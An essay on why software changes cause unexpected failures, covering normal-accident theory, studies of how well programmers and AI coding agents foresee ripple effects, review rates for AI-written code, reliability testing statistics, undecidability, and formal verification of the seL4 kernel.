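Each of these failures was avoidable, at least in hindsight, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that organisations running some kinds of systems cannot avoid all such failures. He developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where a small local problem and the operators' misunderstanding of the plant's condition nearly led to a disastrous release of radiation.

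*When accidents are normal* reproduces Perrow's definitions of the two properties on which his theory depends. *Interactive complexity* means that components can affect one another outside the normal sequence of production, whether or not anyone designed them to. *Tight coupling* means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Perrow's sense of coupling is narrower than the programmer's, because it concerns how quickly and directly a problem in one place reaches another. The Cloudflare outage had both properties. Few people would have expected a database permission to affect bot detection, and the file reached the whole network before anyone could look at it.

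In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot understand in time. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before the operators can work out what to do. Hatton gives the example of an Airbus A320 whose display showed a series of warnings in August 1988, beginning with the pitch trim and the right landing gear and ending with smoke in a lavatory, where there was no fire. The landing gear really was faulty, and the crew had to fly past the control tower three times so that the controllers could check it by eye.

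Perrow argued that safety devices, the obvious remedy, make the system more complex and can themselves cause accidents. He concluded that systems with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident whatever precautions people take. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts replied by studying *high-reliability organisations*, such as aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. *Organizing for Reliability* describes groups that ran complex, risky operations under time pressure and yet were "nearly error free" in the best cases. The researchers credited habits such as paying constant attention to small failures and letting the people with the most relevant experience decide. They thought good organisation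 could prevent the accidents that Perrow considered inevitable.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They agreed with Perrow that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely, but argued that his classification does not match the accident record. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet commercial aircraft rarely crash and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. He put manufacturing among the least complex and most loosely coupled, yet oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. They thought his mistake was to classify whole industries, because engineers can choose how tightly to couple each design. Spacecraft designers, for instance, deliberately keep their systems loosely coupled.

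The same objection weakens the case for high-reliability organisations. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits the handover of aircraft between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Leveson and colleagues attribute its safety to this loose coupling. If they are right, air traffic control is not evidence that good habits overcome tight coupling. They also point out that the researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews had more freedom to delay or divert a flight.

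Leveson and colleagues accept much of what Perrow said about safety devices. The managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather relied partly on a spare seal, but the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail. Leveson and colleagues object, however, that spares are only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective. Engineers can often remove a hazard altogether, which may make the system simpler. This seems to me the weakest point in Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable, because the argument depends on every worthwhile precaution adding complexity.

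Accident counts alone will not settle the dispute, because serious accidents are rare. Even if the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation were as high as 5% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of going 60 years without one. The absence of such a detonation so far therefore rules out a very high risk but not a worrying one. Near misses are just as hard to interpret. Leveson and colleagues note that readers can take the political scientist Scott Sagan's collection of nuclear near misses as proof of either luck or good defences.

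Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make his theory circular. He suggested testing the theory with more rigorous concepts on systems he had not used to develop it. Leveson and colleagues would rate each system's design instead of its industry, distinguish between kinds of coupling, and compare only systems with similar hazards.

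A fair test could combine these proposals. Engineers who did not know the accident records would rate the complexity and coupling of many systems that share the same hazard, and other researchers would rate how well each organisation was run. Perrow's theory predicts that the complex, tightly coupled designs would have more serious accidents even in the best-run organisations. The high-reliability researchers expect good organisation to remove most of the difference. If designers could loosen the coupling and accidents then fell without any change in the organisation, that would favour Leveson's view.

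Software companies would be a good place to try this, because they change their systems constantly and have far more failures to count than nuclear plants do. Published accounts such as Cloudflare's are not enough, because companies mostly write them after serious outages. A researcher would also need records of the many similar changes that caused no trouble.

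## How well programmers and AI tools foresee the effects of a change

To measure how well programmers foresee the effects of a change, a researcher has to ask them what they expect before each edit and then follow every edit, including those that cause no problems. Jørgensen and Sjøberg did this in the software maintenance department of a large Norwegian company (*Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills*, 2002).

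### Fifty-four predictions

The department employed about 110 people and maintained more than 70 programs for payroll, billing, inventory control and similar jobs. Jørgensen and Sjøberg picked 54 maintainers at random and followed the next task each one started. Once a maintainer had understood the task, but before any design or programming, an interviewer asked, "Do you think you know how to solve the task?" The interviewer urged maintainers to answer "yes" only if they saw very little risk of major unexpected problems. The study counted "yes" as a prediction that no such problems would occur, and "maybe" or "no" as a prediction that some would. As soon as the maintainer finished, the interviewer asked whether any had occurred.

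Unexpected problems occurred in 18 of the 54 maintenance tasks. Usually the task was more complicated than it had looked, the change had unexpected ripple effects, or there was trouble with the customer's requirements. The maintainers' predictions about whether problems would occur were right for 31 tasks, too optimistic for 10 and too pessimistic for 13.

The maintainers' predictions were right 31 times out of 54 (57%), but their confidence was almost no guide to the outcome. Of the 33 confident maintainers, 10 (30%) ran into problems, as did 8 of the 21 unsure ones (38%). Predicting "no problems" for every task would have produced 18 errors, compared with the maintainers' 23.

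Jørgensen and Sjøberg also tried a rule with a single variable, which predicts problems if the maintainer added, changed or deleted a total of 75 or more lines. It was wrong 19 times, including 8 times when it was too optimistic. The researchers called this result "amazing", given how much the maintainers knew about the programs and the tasks. But the rule had an unfair advantage, because it used the actual size of the task, which nobody knows until the work is done.

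The rule and the maintainers each marked 21 tasks as risky. Problems occurred in 10 of the tasks the rule marked and 8 of those the maintainers marked, a difference too small to establish that the rule is better than the maintainers. It is more worrying that the maintainers caught only one more problem task than the 7 that picking 21 tasks at random would have caught on average.

In these data, large tasks ran into problems about twice as often as small ones. But problems also occurred in 8 of the 33 tasks below the limit, including one that changed a single line.

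In Jørgensen and Sjøberg's study of software maintainers, experience helped at first. All four maintainers with two years or less in the profession had major problems, but additional years made no clear difference after that. Knowing the particular program seemed to matter more. Only 4 of the 21 maintainers who had helped write the part they were changing had problems, compared with 14 of the other 33. This difference could be due to chance, because the researchers ran eight statistical tests, but their other measures also linked greater familiarity with fewer problems.

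However, those 21 maintainers predicted no better than the others, and were right 57% of the time compared with 58%. Familiarity may have reduced the number of surprises, but it did not make the rest easier to foresee. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest benefit. *The prediction ability of experienced software maintainers*, which covers 109 tasks at a large Norwegian organisation, found an exception for small, simple corrections, where an experienced maintainer's prediction deserved more confidence than a novice's.

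Jørgensen and Sjøberg's main explanation is poor feedback. Maintainers learned whether their programs worked, but nobody recorded their predictions and checked them afterwards. Maintainers also predicted by recalling a few similar tasks, which is a poor way to judge how often problems occur overall. In early follow-up experiments, developers received feedback on their accuracy immediately after each prediction. A few improved quickly but most did not, so missing feedback cannot be the whole explanation.

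The follow-up work suggested two further obstacles. First, some developers left very unlikely problems out of their estimates, even after seeing that one or another of them often occurred. If a task can go wrong in 50 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one problem is about 40%. Second, other professionals took confident predictions as a sign of knowledge, even when cautious predictions were clearly more accurate, which gives a maintainer who wants to look competent a reason to answer confidently.

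The measure is crude. Someone who knows how to solve a task may still expect trouble, and people may disagree about which problems are "major". A prediction that was right about the code can also turn out wrong because a customer changes their mind. The study therefore measured how well people foresee trouble of any kind, not just ripple effects.

### The classes nobody named

A more specific test is to ask programmers which parts of a program they will have to change. Lindvall and Sandahl (1998), in *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, studied this at the telecommunications company Ericsson. As a normal part of planning a new release, developers listed the *classes* they would have to edit for each new requirement. A class is a kind of module that groups data with the operations on it. Lindvall and Sandahl could then compare these lists with the classes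 the developers actually changed.

Lindvall (2003), in a four-year study titled *Impact analysis in software evolution*, reports that many more parts of the software changed than the developers had predicted, and that the developers were unaware of their own strengths and weaknesses at predicting change.

The developers were mostly right about the classes they named, but they missed many others. Jönsson and Lindvall, in *Impact Analysis*, describe such predictions as the minimum amount of work, because the real job can be larger but not smaller. Missing a class is an easier mistake than naming one wrongly, because a developer only has to overlook a dependency, not imagine one that does not exist.

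Jönsson and Lindvall also state that practitioners on an industrial project in the late 1990s underestimated the amount of change by a factor of three. They almost certainly mean the Ericsson project. If the factor refers to classes, and every class the developers listed did change, they foresaw about one changed class in three. Lindvall worked on both the original study and the later summary, so he was well placed to know, but his statement is not independent confirmation. One project also can't show that three is a typical factor.

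A simple model helps to explain how the missing changes could add up. Following a 1972 paper by Haney, it assigns each pair of modules a probability that a change in one will require a change in the other. Suppose a program has 20 modules and this probability is always 4%. One edit then requires 19 × 0.04 = 0.76 further edits on average. Those require 0.76 × 0.76 more, and so on. The expected total, including the first edit and any repeated edits to the same module, is 1/(1 − 0.76), or about 4.2 edits. A developer who foresaw only the first edit and its direct consequences would expect 1.76.

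The total is also very sensitive to the probability. At 5%, each edit requires 0.95 further edits on average, and the expected total rises to 20. A developer would need very good judgement to tell a 4% dependency from a 5% one, yet the program with 5% dependencies needs almost five times as many edits. Real programs are less uniform, but a small misjudgement about how tightly the parts depend on each other can still produce a large error in the plan.

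### How often small changes and fixes go wrong

DSC's managers felt that a small change to their telephone software could do only a little damage. In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, Purushothaman and Perry tested an opposing claim, made by an industry "guru", that half of all one-line changes are wrong. They used the change history of one part of 5ESS, Lucent's telephone switching software. That part contained nearly 2 million lines, and its history recorded 72,258 changes to files.

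Nearly 10% of the changes affected only one line. Such changes are at least as common in open-source software. Riehle's *The dominance of small code contributions* found that one line was the most common size, making up more than 12% of a sample of over 8 million contributions.

Fewer than 4% of the one-line changes in 5ESS introduced an error. The rate was about 2% when programmers inserted a line and nearly 5% when they modified one. For changes of more than 500 lines, the rate was close to 50%. The guru's estimate was therefore more than ten times too high, at least for this project. Its programmers inspected each other's code, which Purushothaman and Perry think may explain the low rate. One-line changes are so common that a 4% error rate would still mean up to about 38,000 faulty ones in Riehle's sample.

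However, the method excludes ripple effects. Purushothaman and Perry counted a change as an error if a later bug fix altered the same lines, and they acknowledge that they ignored defects in other parts of the program. If the pharmacy had solved its problem by giving the screen a fourth digit, deleting the midnight reset would have counted as a correct change. The study found no credible evidence that deleting fewer than ten lines caused errors, but its method is especially unsuited to deletions because a later fix cannot alter a line that no longer exists.

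Purushothaman and Perry conclude that their result supports the usual practice of checking one-line changes less thoroughly. This follows only if errors elsewhere in the program are also rare, which their data cannot show.

Bug fixes seem to go wrong more often than other changes. Purushothaman and Perry say that nearly 40% of the fixes in 5ESS introduced new bugs, but that figure is probably too high. They derived it from lines that programmers had changed more than once, so the total appears to leave out fixes that needed no further work. A second fix to the same line may also repair a fault that existed before the first fix.

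*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, gives a more cautious estimate. They examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. The lower figure is close to the one in seven that Hatton cites. For concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, 39% of the fixes were wrong.

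Repairing one regression can accidentally cause another. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues examined such cases in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*. These cases do not prove that repairing code is inherently riskier than extending it, because bugs tend to occur in code that is already hard to understand, where any edit might have a high error rate.

Yin and colleagues also found that developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. That fits the Norwegian evidence that familiarity reduces trouble, but estimating how much it helps would also require knowing what share of the *correct* fixes came from developers new to the files.

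### What a programmer would need to find out

In *Developers Ask Reachability Questions*, LaToza and Myers watched 13 developers work in a laboratory and linked half of the bugs the developers introduced to *reachability questions*. A reachability question is a search along the paths a program can take for statements that meet some condition. Before deleting the midnight reset, the pharmacy's programmer needed to ask which statements could later receive the ticket number and whether any of them would mishandle a number above 999.

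The search is hard because the ticket number may have a different name in the screen module, and the path to it may pass through several functions that also do other things. Many paths that look possible in the code can never run, because the conditions for taking them contradict each other. LaToza and Myers also surveyed 460 professional developers, and concluded from their research that reachability questions are common and often take a long time to answer. The laboratory study had only 13 participants, so the exact share of bugs is uncertain, and a developer who had found the answer might still have made the mistake. But the laboratory result suggests that a programmer can understand every line she edits and still lack a fact she needs to avoid a bug.

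### Tools that trace the effects of a change

*Change impact analysis* means working out which parts of a system an edit affects. Programmers can do it by reading documents and asking colleagues, or by using a tool. As Jönsson and Lindvall describe the procedure, the tool starts with the parts that the programmer expects to change, called the *starting impact set*. It adds the parts that depend on those, then the parts that depend on the additions, until it finds nothing new. The result is the *estimated impact set*. Once the work is finished, the programmer can compare this estimate with the *actual impact set*, which contains the parts that were changed.

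To predict the effects of a change, a tool needs a map of dependencies. It can build one from the source code by recording which functions call each other and which statements read a value that another statement sets. *Program slicing*, which Weiser introduced in 1979, keeps only the code that affects a chosen variable. Alternatively, people can record links between requirements, designs and code as they build the system. These links can include documents that a code analyser cannot analyse, but somebody has to keep the links up to date.

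A map built from code usually lists too many parts, because it shows where an effect could travel, not whether it will. If five other parts depend on each part, with no overlap, an edit can reach 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 parts in three steps. Langdon's experiments suggest that most disturbances disappear on the way, but a tool cannot assume this, and no procedure can decide for every program which paths can run. A cautious tool therefore lists every part it cannot rule out. If only 8 of the 155 parts need attention, the programmer has to inspect about 19 parts for each one that matters, and may soon stop reading the list.

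Another kind of tool runs the program and lists only the parts that the changed code influenced during those runs. This list is shorter and has fewer false alarms, but it omits effects that occur only with inputs nobody tried. Combining the methods changes the balance between false alarms and omissions but does not remove the tradeoff.

Both kinds of tool also miss dependencies outside the code they examine. At Cloudflare, a database permission affected the bot detection software through a query result and a data file. Jönsson and Lindvall report a similar concern, that existing methods suit dependencies inside a program better than those between separate systems. At the pharmacy, an accountant used ticket numbers to count customers, a dependency that no map of the code would have included.

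Even from a perfect list, the pharmacy's programmer would have learned only that the screen receives the ticket number. He would still have had to open the screen module and notice that it allowed for three digits. Perhaps this is one reason programmers often don't use such tools. Jiang, McMillan and Santelices studied how programmers analyse the impact of changes while debugging and found that none used an impact analysis tool.

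### What AI coding agents break

An *AI coding agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit code and run programs. Agents could in principle overcome some of these limits, because they can read more code in an hour than a person can and do not get bored by repeated false alarms. However, measurements from 2026 show that they still often break things that worked.

*TensorBench* (2026) gave agents tasks in a numerical computing framework and then ran the framework's existing tests. It found that 16.1% of Claude 4.7's patches broke at least one of those tests, compared with 27.1% of Claude 4.6's. The figures for three successive versions of Codex were 28.1%, 36.7% and 23.6%, although each version completed more of the tasks than the one before. An agent can therefore get better at completing tasks while breaking existing features more often.

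The newest model from each company did best, so these rates may soon be out of date. They also can't be compared with the error rates that Yin and colleagues reported, which count faulty fixes that had reached users. Programmers also break existing tests, but they usually fix the problem before anyone else sees it.

Agents have particular trouble preserving earlier decisions. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested them on chains of requests, each building on the code from the previous ones. For every model, the first failure in a chain was most often a regression, with regressions making up 37% to 55% of first failures. In 1,111 of the 1,251 places where protected tests broke, the tests belonged to an earlier request in the same chain. The agents had broken behaviour they had built themselves in conversations they could no longer see, and they had never seen the tests.

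In one case, the agent wrote *decorators* (wrappers that add behaviour to a function) for the eighth request. It later concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned them, and two tests from the eighth request then failed. The pharmacy's second programmer made much the same mistake about a colleague's work.

An automated judge in the same study suspected that about a third of all failures came from the benchmark rather than the agents, for instance because a test was stricter than the request. With both agents and human programmers, it is hard to say whether changing a behaviour was a mistake if nobody wrote down that it had to stay the same.

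If agents break code because they don't know what depends on it, giving them a map of the dependencies should help. *TDAD* (2026) tested this by showing an agent which existing tests depended on the code it was about to edit. With the map, the agent produced one patch that broke every previously passing test, compared with three when it had no help and five when it only had instructions to work from tests. In one task, the agent broke all 322 tests without help and 12 with the map.

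These numbers are too small to show that the instructions did harm, but they provide no evidence that telling an agent to work carefully can replace telling it what depends on what. The map may also have helped partly by making the agent more cautious. The agent submitted 74 patches with the map and 86 without it, because it gave up more often when the map indicated a risk. Avoiding a risky change is sometimes right, but it doesn't solve the user's problem.

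### More changes and fewer human readers

Agents also affect how many changes a company makes and how closely people check them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double their output with AI. Their output nearly doubled, measured in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the main program. The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

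He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many *reverts*, which are changes whose only purpose is to undo an earlier change. Reverts as a share of all changes therefore stayed flat or fell. This is evidence against the fear that AI would flood the company with changes so bad that developers had to withdraw them.

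The revert rate is much weaker evidence about the total harm. Even if the failure rate per change stays constant, twice as many changes produce twice as many failures, and the researchers estimate that each developer made 40% more reverts. A revert also happens only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Developers often write a further fix instead, which does not count as a revert, and the pharmacy's staff just restarted the program. If fewer people read each change, they may also notice fewer faults, which would keep the revert rate low even though the faults remained.

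He and colleagues also found that AI-written pull requests were less likely than others to be reverts. A revert undoes an earlier change, so this finding does not show whether developers had to undo AI-written changes more or less often than others. To measure that, researchers would have to follow each AI-written change for months and count the later failures and repairs it caused, including those in other modules.

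Whether AI-written changes get less review than others depends partly on who submits them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this share hardly changed after agents arrived. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, to below 30%. This group's work was therefore already reviewed less than others' before the tools arrived.

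AI reviewers can make up for some of the lost human attention. An agent that read both of the pharmacy's modules might well have noticed the three-digit limit, because it was in the code. But *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding more reviewing agents cannot eliminate the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements and the same incomplete description of the world in which the program will run. The paper adds that agents often lack the organisation-specific knowledge that experienced developers use to fill such gaps. Ten agents reading the pharmacy's code would be no more likely than one to find out about the accountant, though one of her colleagues might have known.

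## What tests and proofs can show about a changed program

Even when nobody can reliably predict what an edit will do, a programmer can check the changed program before anyone depends on it. They can test it by running it on chosen inputs and examining the outputs, or they can prove something about its behaviour on every input.

### Running the old tests again

*Regression testing* means keeping a collection of tests and rerunning all of them after each edit. Each test consists of an input and the output the program should give. If a test passed before the edit and fails afterwards, either the edit broke something or the test describes behaviour the programmer meant to change. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) counts the use of such automated tests as a mark of competence.

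Suppose the pharmacy's first programmer had left a test that moved the clock past midnight and expected ticket 1. The test would have failed once the second programmer deleted the reset, and he would reasonably have deleted the test too, because it checked for the behaviour he wanted to remove. A test that printed a thousand tickets would have caught the real problem, but nobody had a reason to write one while the count went back to zero every night. Programmers often add such a test after the failure, so regression tests protect best against mistakes that somebody has already made.

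Tests also can't help if nobody runs them on the part that changed. According to Shaw's paraphrase of CrowdStrike's first analysis of its 2024 failure, in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), the company had validated its code in February, the code had worked for months, and the company released only data on the night of the failure. The faulty data file caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems.

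Dijkstra's best-known remark about testing is that it can show the presence of errors but not their absence. If the test itself is right, a failure proves that the program has a fault, but a pass proves only that the program works for that input in that state. A similar input may still fail, because software's behaviour can change abruptly between neighbouring values. Testers can rule out errors only in a part small enough for them to test every possible case. The delivery firm, for example, could check every possible weight to confirm that its price comparison was right. Jackson accepts that this can be done for some small components, but says that a typical test of a whole system covers a vanishingly small share of the possible cases.

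### What failure-free running is worth

A long run without failures is still evidence that failures are rare, and its length can be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a program fails at random, on average λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If λ were 3/n, that chance would be e^(−3), or about 5%. After n failure-free hours, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand failure-free hours, almost six weeks, rules out at that confidence only rates above one failure in about 330 hours.

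Some systems have to be much more reliable than that. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most often quoted requirement as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per 10^9 hours in civil aircraft. This limit is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the limit would take about 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

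Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a first failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system with a one in 10^9 chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years to produce a failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli say such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

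Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with a different argument. They consider an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. To justify more confidence than this, the observer would need strong grounds beyond the failure-free run itself.

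Finding and fixing faults improves a program, but more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. This is probably because the faults that cause failures most often are found first, so each later repair removes a rarer one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli estimated how much testing six experimental programs would need to bring the chance of failure down to one in 10^9 for a ten-hour mission, assuming that reliability kept improving at its early rate. Finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

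Testers can still measure the reliability of some software, although these results are sometimes read as proof that nobody can. For example, a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor acts only when something goes wrong, and testers can quickly simulate these events, called demands. Using the same kind of calculation, Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, find that 4,600 realistic demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Some reactor protection systems require a rate below one in 10,000, which takes 46,000 demands to show, or 32 days of testing at one demand a minute. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that where such numbers can be obtained, a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

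Reliability requirements have also changed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in 10^9 demands. By the same arithmetic, testing would need 4.6 billion demands without a failure. Faster computers now make very long simulated tests possible, but the simulation may be inaccurate, and the program that judges the outputs may be wrong.

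### How much of the record survives an edit

Those hours and demands are evidence only about the version that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2000 that assessors in Britain's nuclear industry cautiously assumed an edited program was a new one, with no record of reliability. Under that assumption, a one-character edit on the thirty-third day of testing would require the testers to start again from the first day.

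Discarding a program's record of failure-free hours after every edit is probably wasteful for most edits, but it is hard to fault because the harm from a bad edit has no upper limit. The statistical models that track a program's improvement mostly assume that every repair works, or they average out the ones that don't. In the Lucent telephone software, up to 4% of one-line changes introduced an error. At 4%, ten such edits have about a one in three chance of including at least one bad one. The old version's failure-free hours contain no information about how often a new fault would cause a failure.

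A manager might instead argue from the team's record of past changes. Littlewood and Strigini assess this kind of argument with a formula from probability theory. If all n attempts so far have succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A team whose last 50 changes all went well would have a 1 in 52 chance, about 2%, that the next goes badly. That risk is acceptable for a ticket machine but far too high for an aircraft. The estimate also holds only if the next change resembles the previous 50, and nobody has a convincing way to measure that resemblance for software.

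Other engineers carry evidence over from one version to the next. They replace the weakest part of a proven machine, test the new part, and conclude that the whole machine is at least as good as before. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this reasoning can fail, because strengthening one beam may move the load onto another not designed to bear it. With large programs, the evidence suggests that reliability eventually levels off, when the next repair is as likely to do harm as good. Littlewood and Strigini would trust such an argument only where the interactions between parts are simple and well understood, for instance where the hardware stops one program from writing into another's memory.

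So the old record is still good evidence about any part of the program that the edit can be shown not to affect. At the pharmacy, the screen module's years without failure would have been good evidence only if someone had shown that the new way of counting could not send it unfamiliar input.

### Testing a few conditions at a time

The statistics so far assume that testers use no knowledge of the program's internals and draw inputs at random, in the proportions that users would supply them. A tester who knows what usually triggers failures can choose better inputs. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined how many conditions had to hold at once for a fault to cause a failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only on high power with the timer set to 20 minutes, the number is two.

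Researchers analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated failure required four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70% of the failures, and none required more than six. Failures in products already in use did not require rarer combinations of conditions than failures in software still in development, which surprised the researchers.

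If this pattern holds, testing takes much less work. A device with 20 inputs that can each have 10 values has 10^20 complete settings, far too many to try. But if no failure depends on more than four inputs, the tests only need to cover every combination of values for each group of four inputs. There are 4,845 such groups, each with 10,000 combinations, for a total of about 48 million. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers one combination from every group. If no test repeated a combination already covered, 10,000 tests would be enough. Some repetition is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues put the realistic number at about 20,000. To cover only pairs of inputs, one tool needed 180 tests.

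A computer that runs ten tests a second finishes 20,000 in about half an hour, so a team could repeat them after every edit. Somebody normally has to work out the right answer for each test, but where an edit should leave behaviour unchanged, the tester can run the old and new versions and look for differences instead.

The evidence is incomplete, because only 109 of the 342 recalls had enough detail for researchers to count the conditions. Researchers can also count only the failures that somebody noticed, and a fault that needs eight conditions at once may have gone unnoticed because it needs so many. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports several studies in which covering combinations of four to six conditions found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but it adds that this does not guarantee finding every fault.

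A bigger difficulty is that real inputs have more than ten values, so testers divide them into classes whose members they expect the program to treat alike, and test one member of each. If the delivery firm's tester tries one light parcel and one heavy one, they will miss the mistake at exactly 2,000 grams, even though a single condition triggers it. Kuhn and colleagues classify the Ariane 5 failure as a single-condition failure because a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4 had reached was enough to cause it, but a tester still had to think of trying such a velocity. They also warn that the method suits programs less well when the order of events matters. The pharmacy's screen failed after 999 earlier button presses, so testing combinations of settings on the first press would not have revealed the fault.

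### Why no tool can always tell whether an edit matters

Comparing two versions on 20,000 inputs leaves other inputs unchecked, and no tool can determine for every program whether an edit changes its behavior on any input. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a question is about what a program does rather than how its text is written, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

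An example shows why this applies to edits. Suppose the old version of a program returns an answer immediately, and the new version first runs some other program P, ignores its output, and then returns the same answer. Apart from the delay, the two versions agree if P halts, but the new version never answers if P runs forever. A tool that could always tell whether an edited program agrees with the old version could therefore tell whether any program P halts.

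Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt. Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own text, loops forever if the prediction is "halts", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". Either way, the prediction is wrong, so the procedure can't exist.

P could be a short, simple program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have worked on it since 1742. Determining whether this edit matters would settle the conjecture.

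The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. A machine with finitely many states must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, so an observer could wait to see which happens. But even a kilobyte of memory has too many possible states to wait this out in practice.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that succeeds with every program, but a proof about one particular program can still be possible. If P counts to ten, for example, anyone can prove that it halts. Practical tools work within the theorem's limit by allowing a third answer, "don't know". Programmers can make that answer rarer by keeping to a restricted part of a language where such questions are easier to settle.

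### A proved kernel and a proved compiler

*Formal verification* is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. People write the specification in formal logic and then write the proof, usually with software that fills in routine steps. A checking program confirms that every step follows from the ones before it.

For the pharmacy, the specification might be that the screen always shows the number of the ticket being served. To prove this, someone must show that the number never has more than three digits. With the midnight reset in place, that follows if the pharmacy never prints more than 999 tickets in a day, an assumption that must now be written down. When the second programmer deletes the reset and runs the checker again, that step of the proof fails. He learns before the new version goes live what depended on the line he removed, which he could not have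 learned from a test with twenty tickets and a clock moved past midnight.

The best-known example at a realistic scale is seL4, the *kernel* of an operating system. A kernel has full control of the hardware and decides which memory other programs may use, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, the kernel consisted of 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which programmers write in the processor's own instructions. The group proved that 7,500 of the C lines do only what the specification allows. In particular, the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

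The first proof assumed that the assembly code, the code that starts the machine, the hardware and the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the processor, all worked correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe later work that removed some of these assumptions. They proved that the translated instructions behave as the C code specifies, so a fault in the compiler could no longer invalidate the result. They also proved that the kernel correctly enforces its rules on who may access what.

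The first proof of the seL4 kernel ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of C. Designing, documenting, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools that a second project would not have to repeat. A post on the seL4 project, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), puts the kernel's cost at two to three times that of ordinary software with no special assurance, and cites for comparison an older estimate of about $1,000 a line for a competitor's high-assurance kernel. The seL4 estimate comes from people with a stake in the method, though they acknowledge that it costs more than ordinary software.

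The seL4 team, whose proof ran to 3,500 pages, reported in 2009 that small local improvements to the program took little work to prove again. A new operation that bundled several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. But a change to the way programs reply to each other's messages took about a person-year of proof repair. It affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on. Here too, the size of an edit is a poor guide to how far its effects spread. With a proof, though, those effects appear as failed steps that the team can find, rather than as failures when the program is in use.

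### What happened when researchers attacked the compilers

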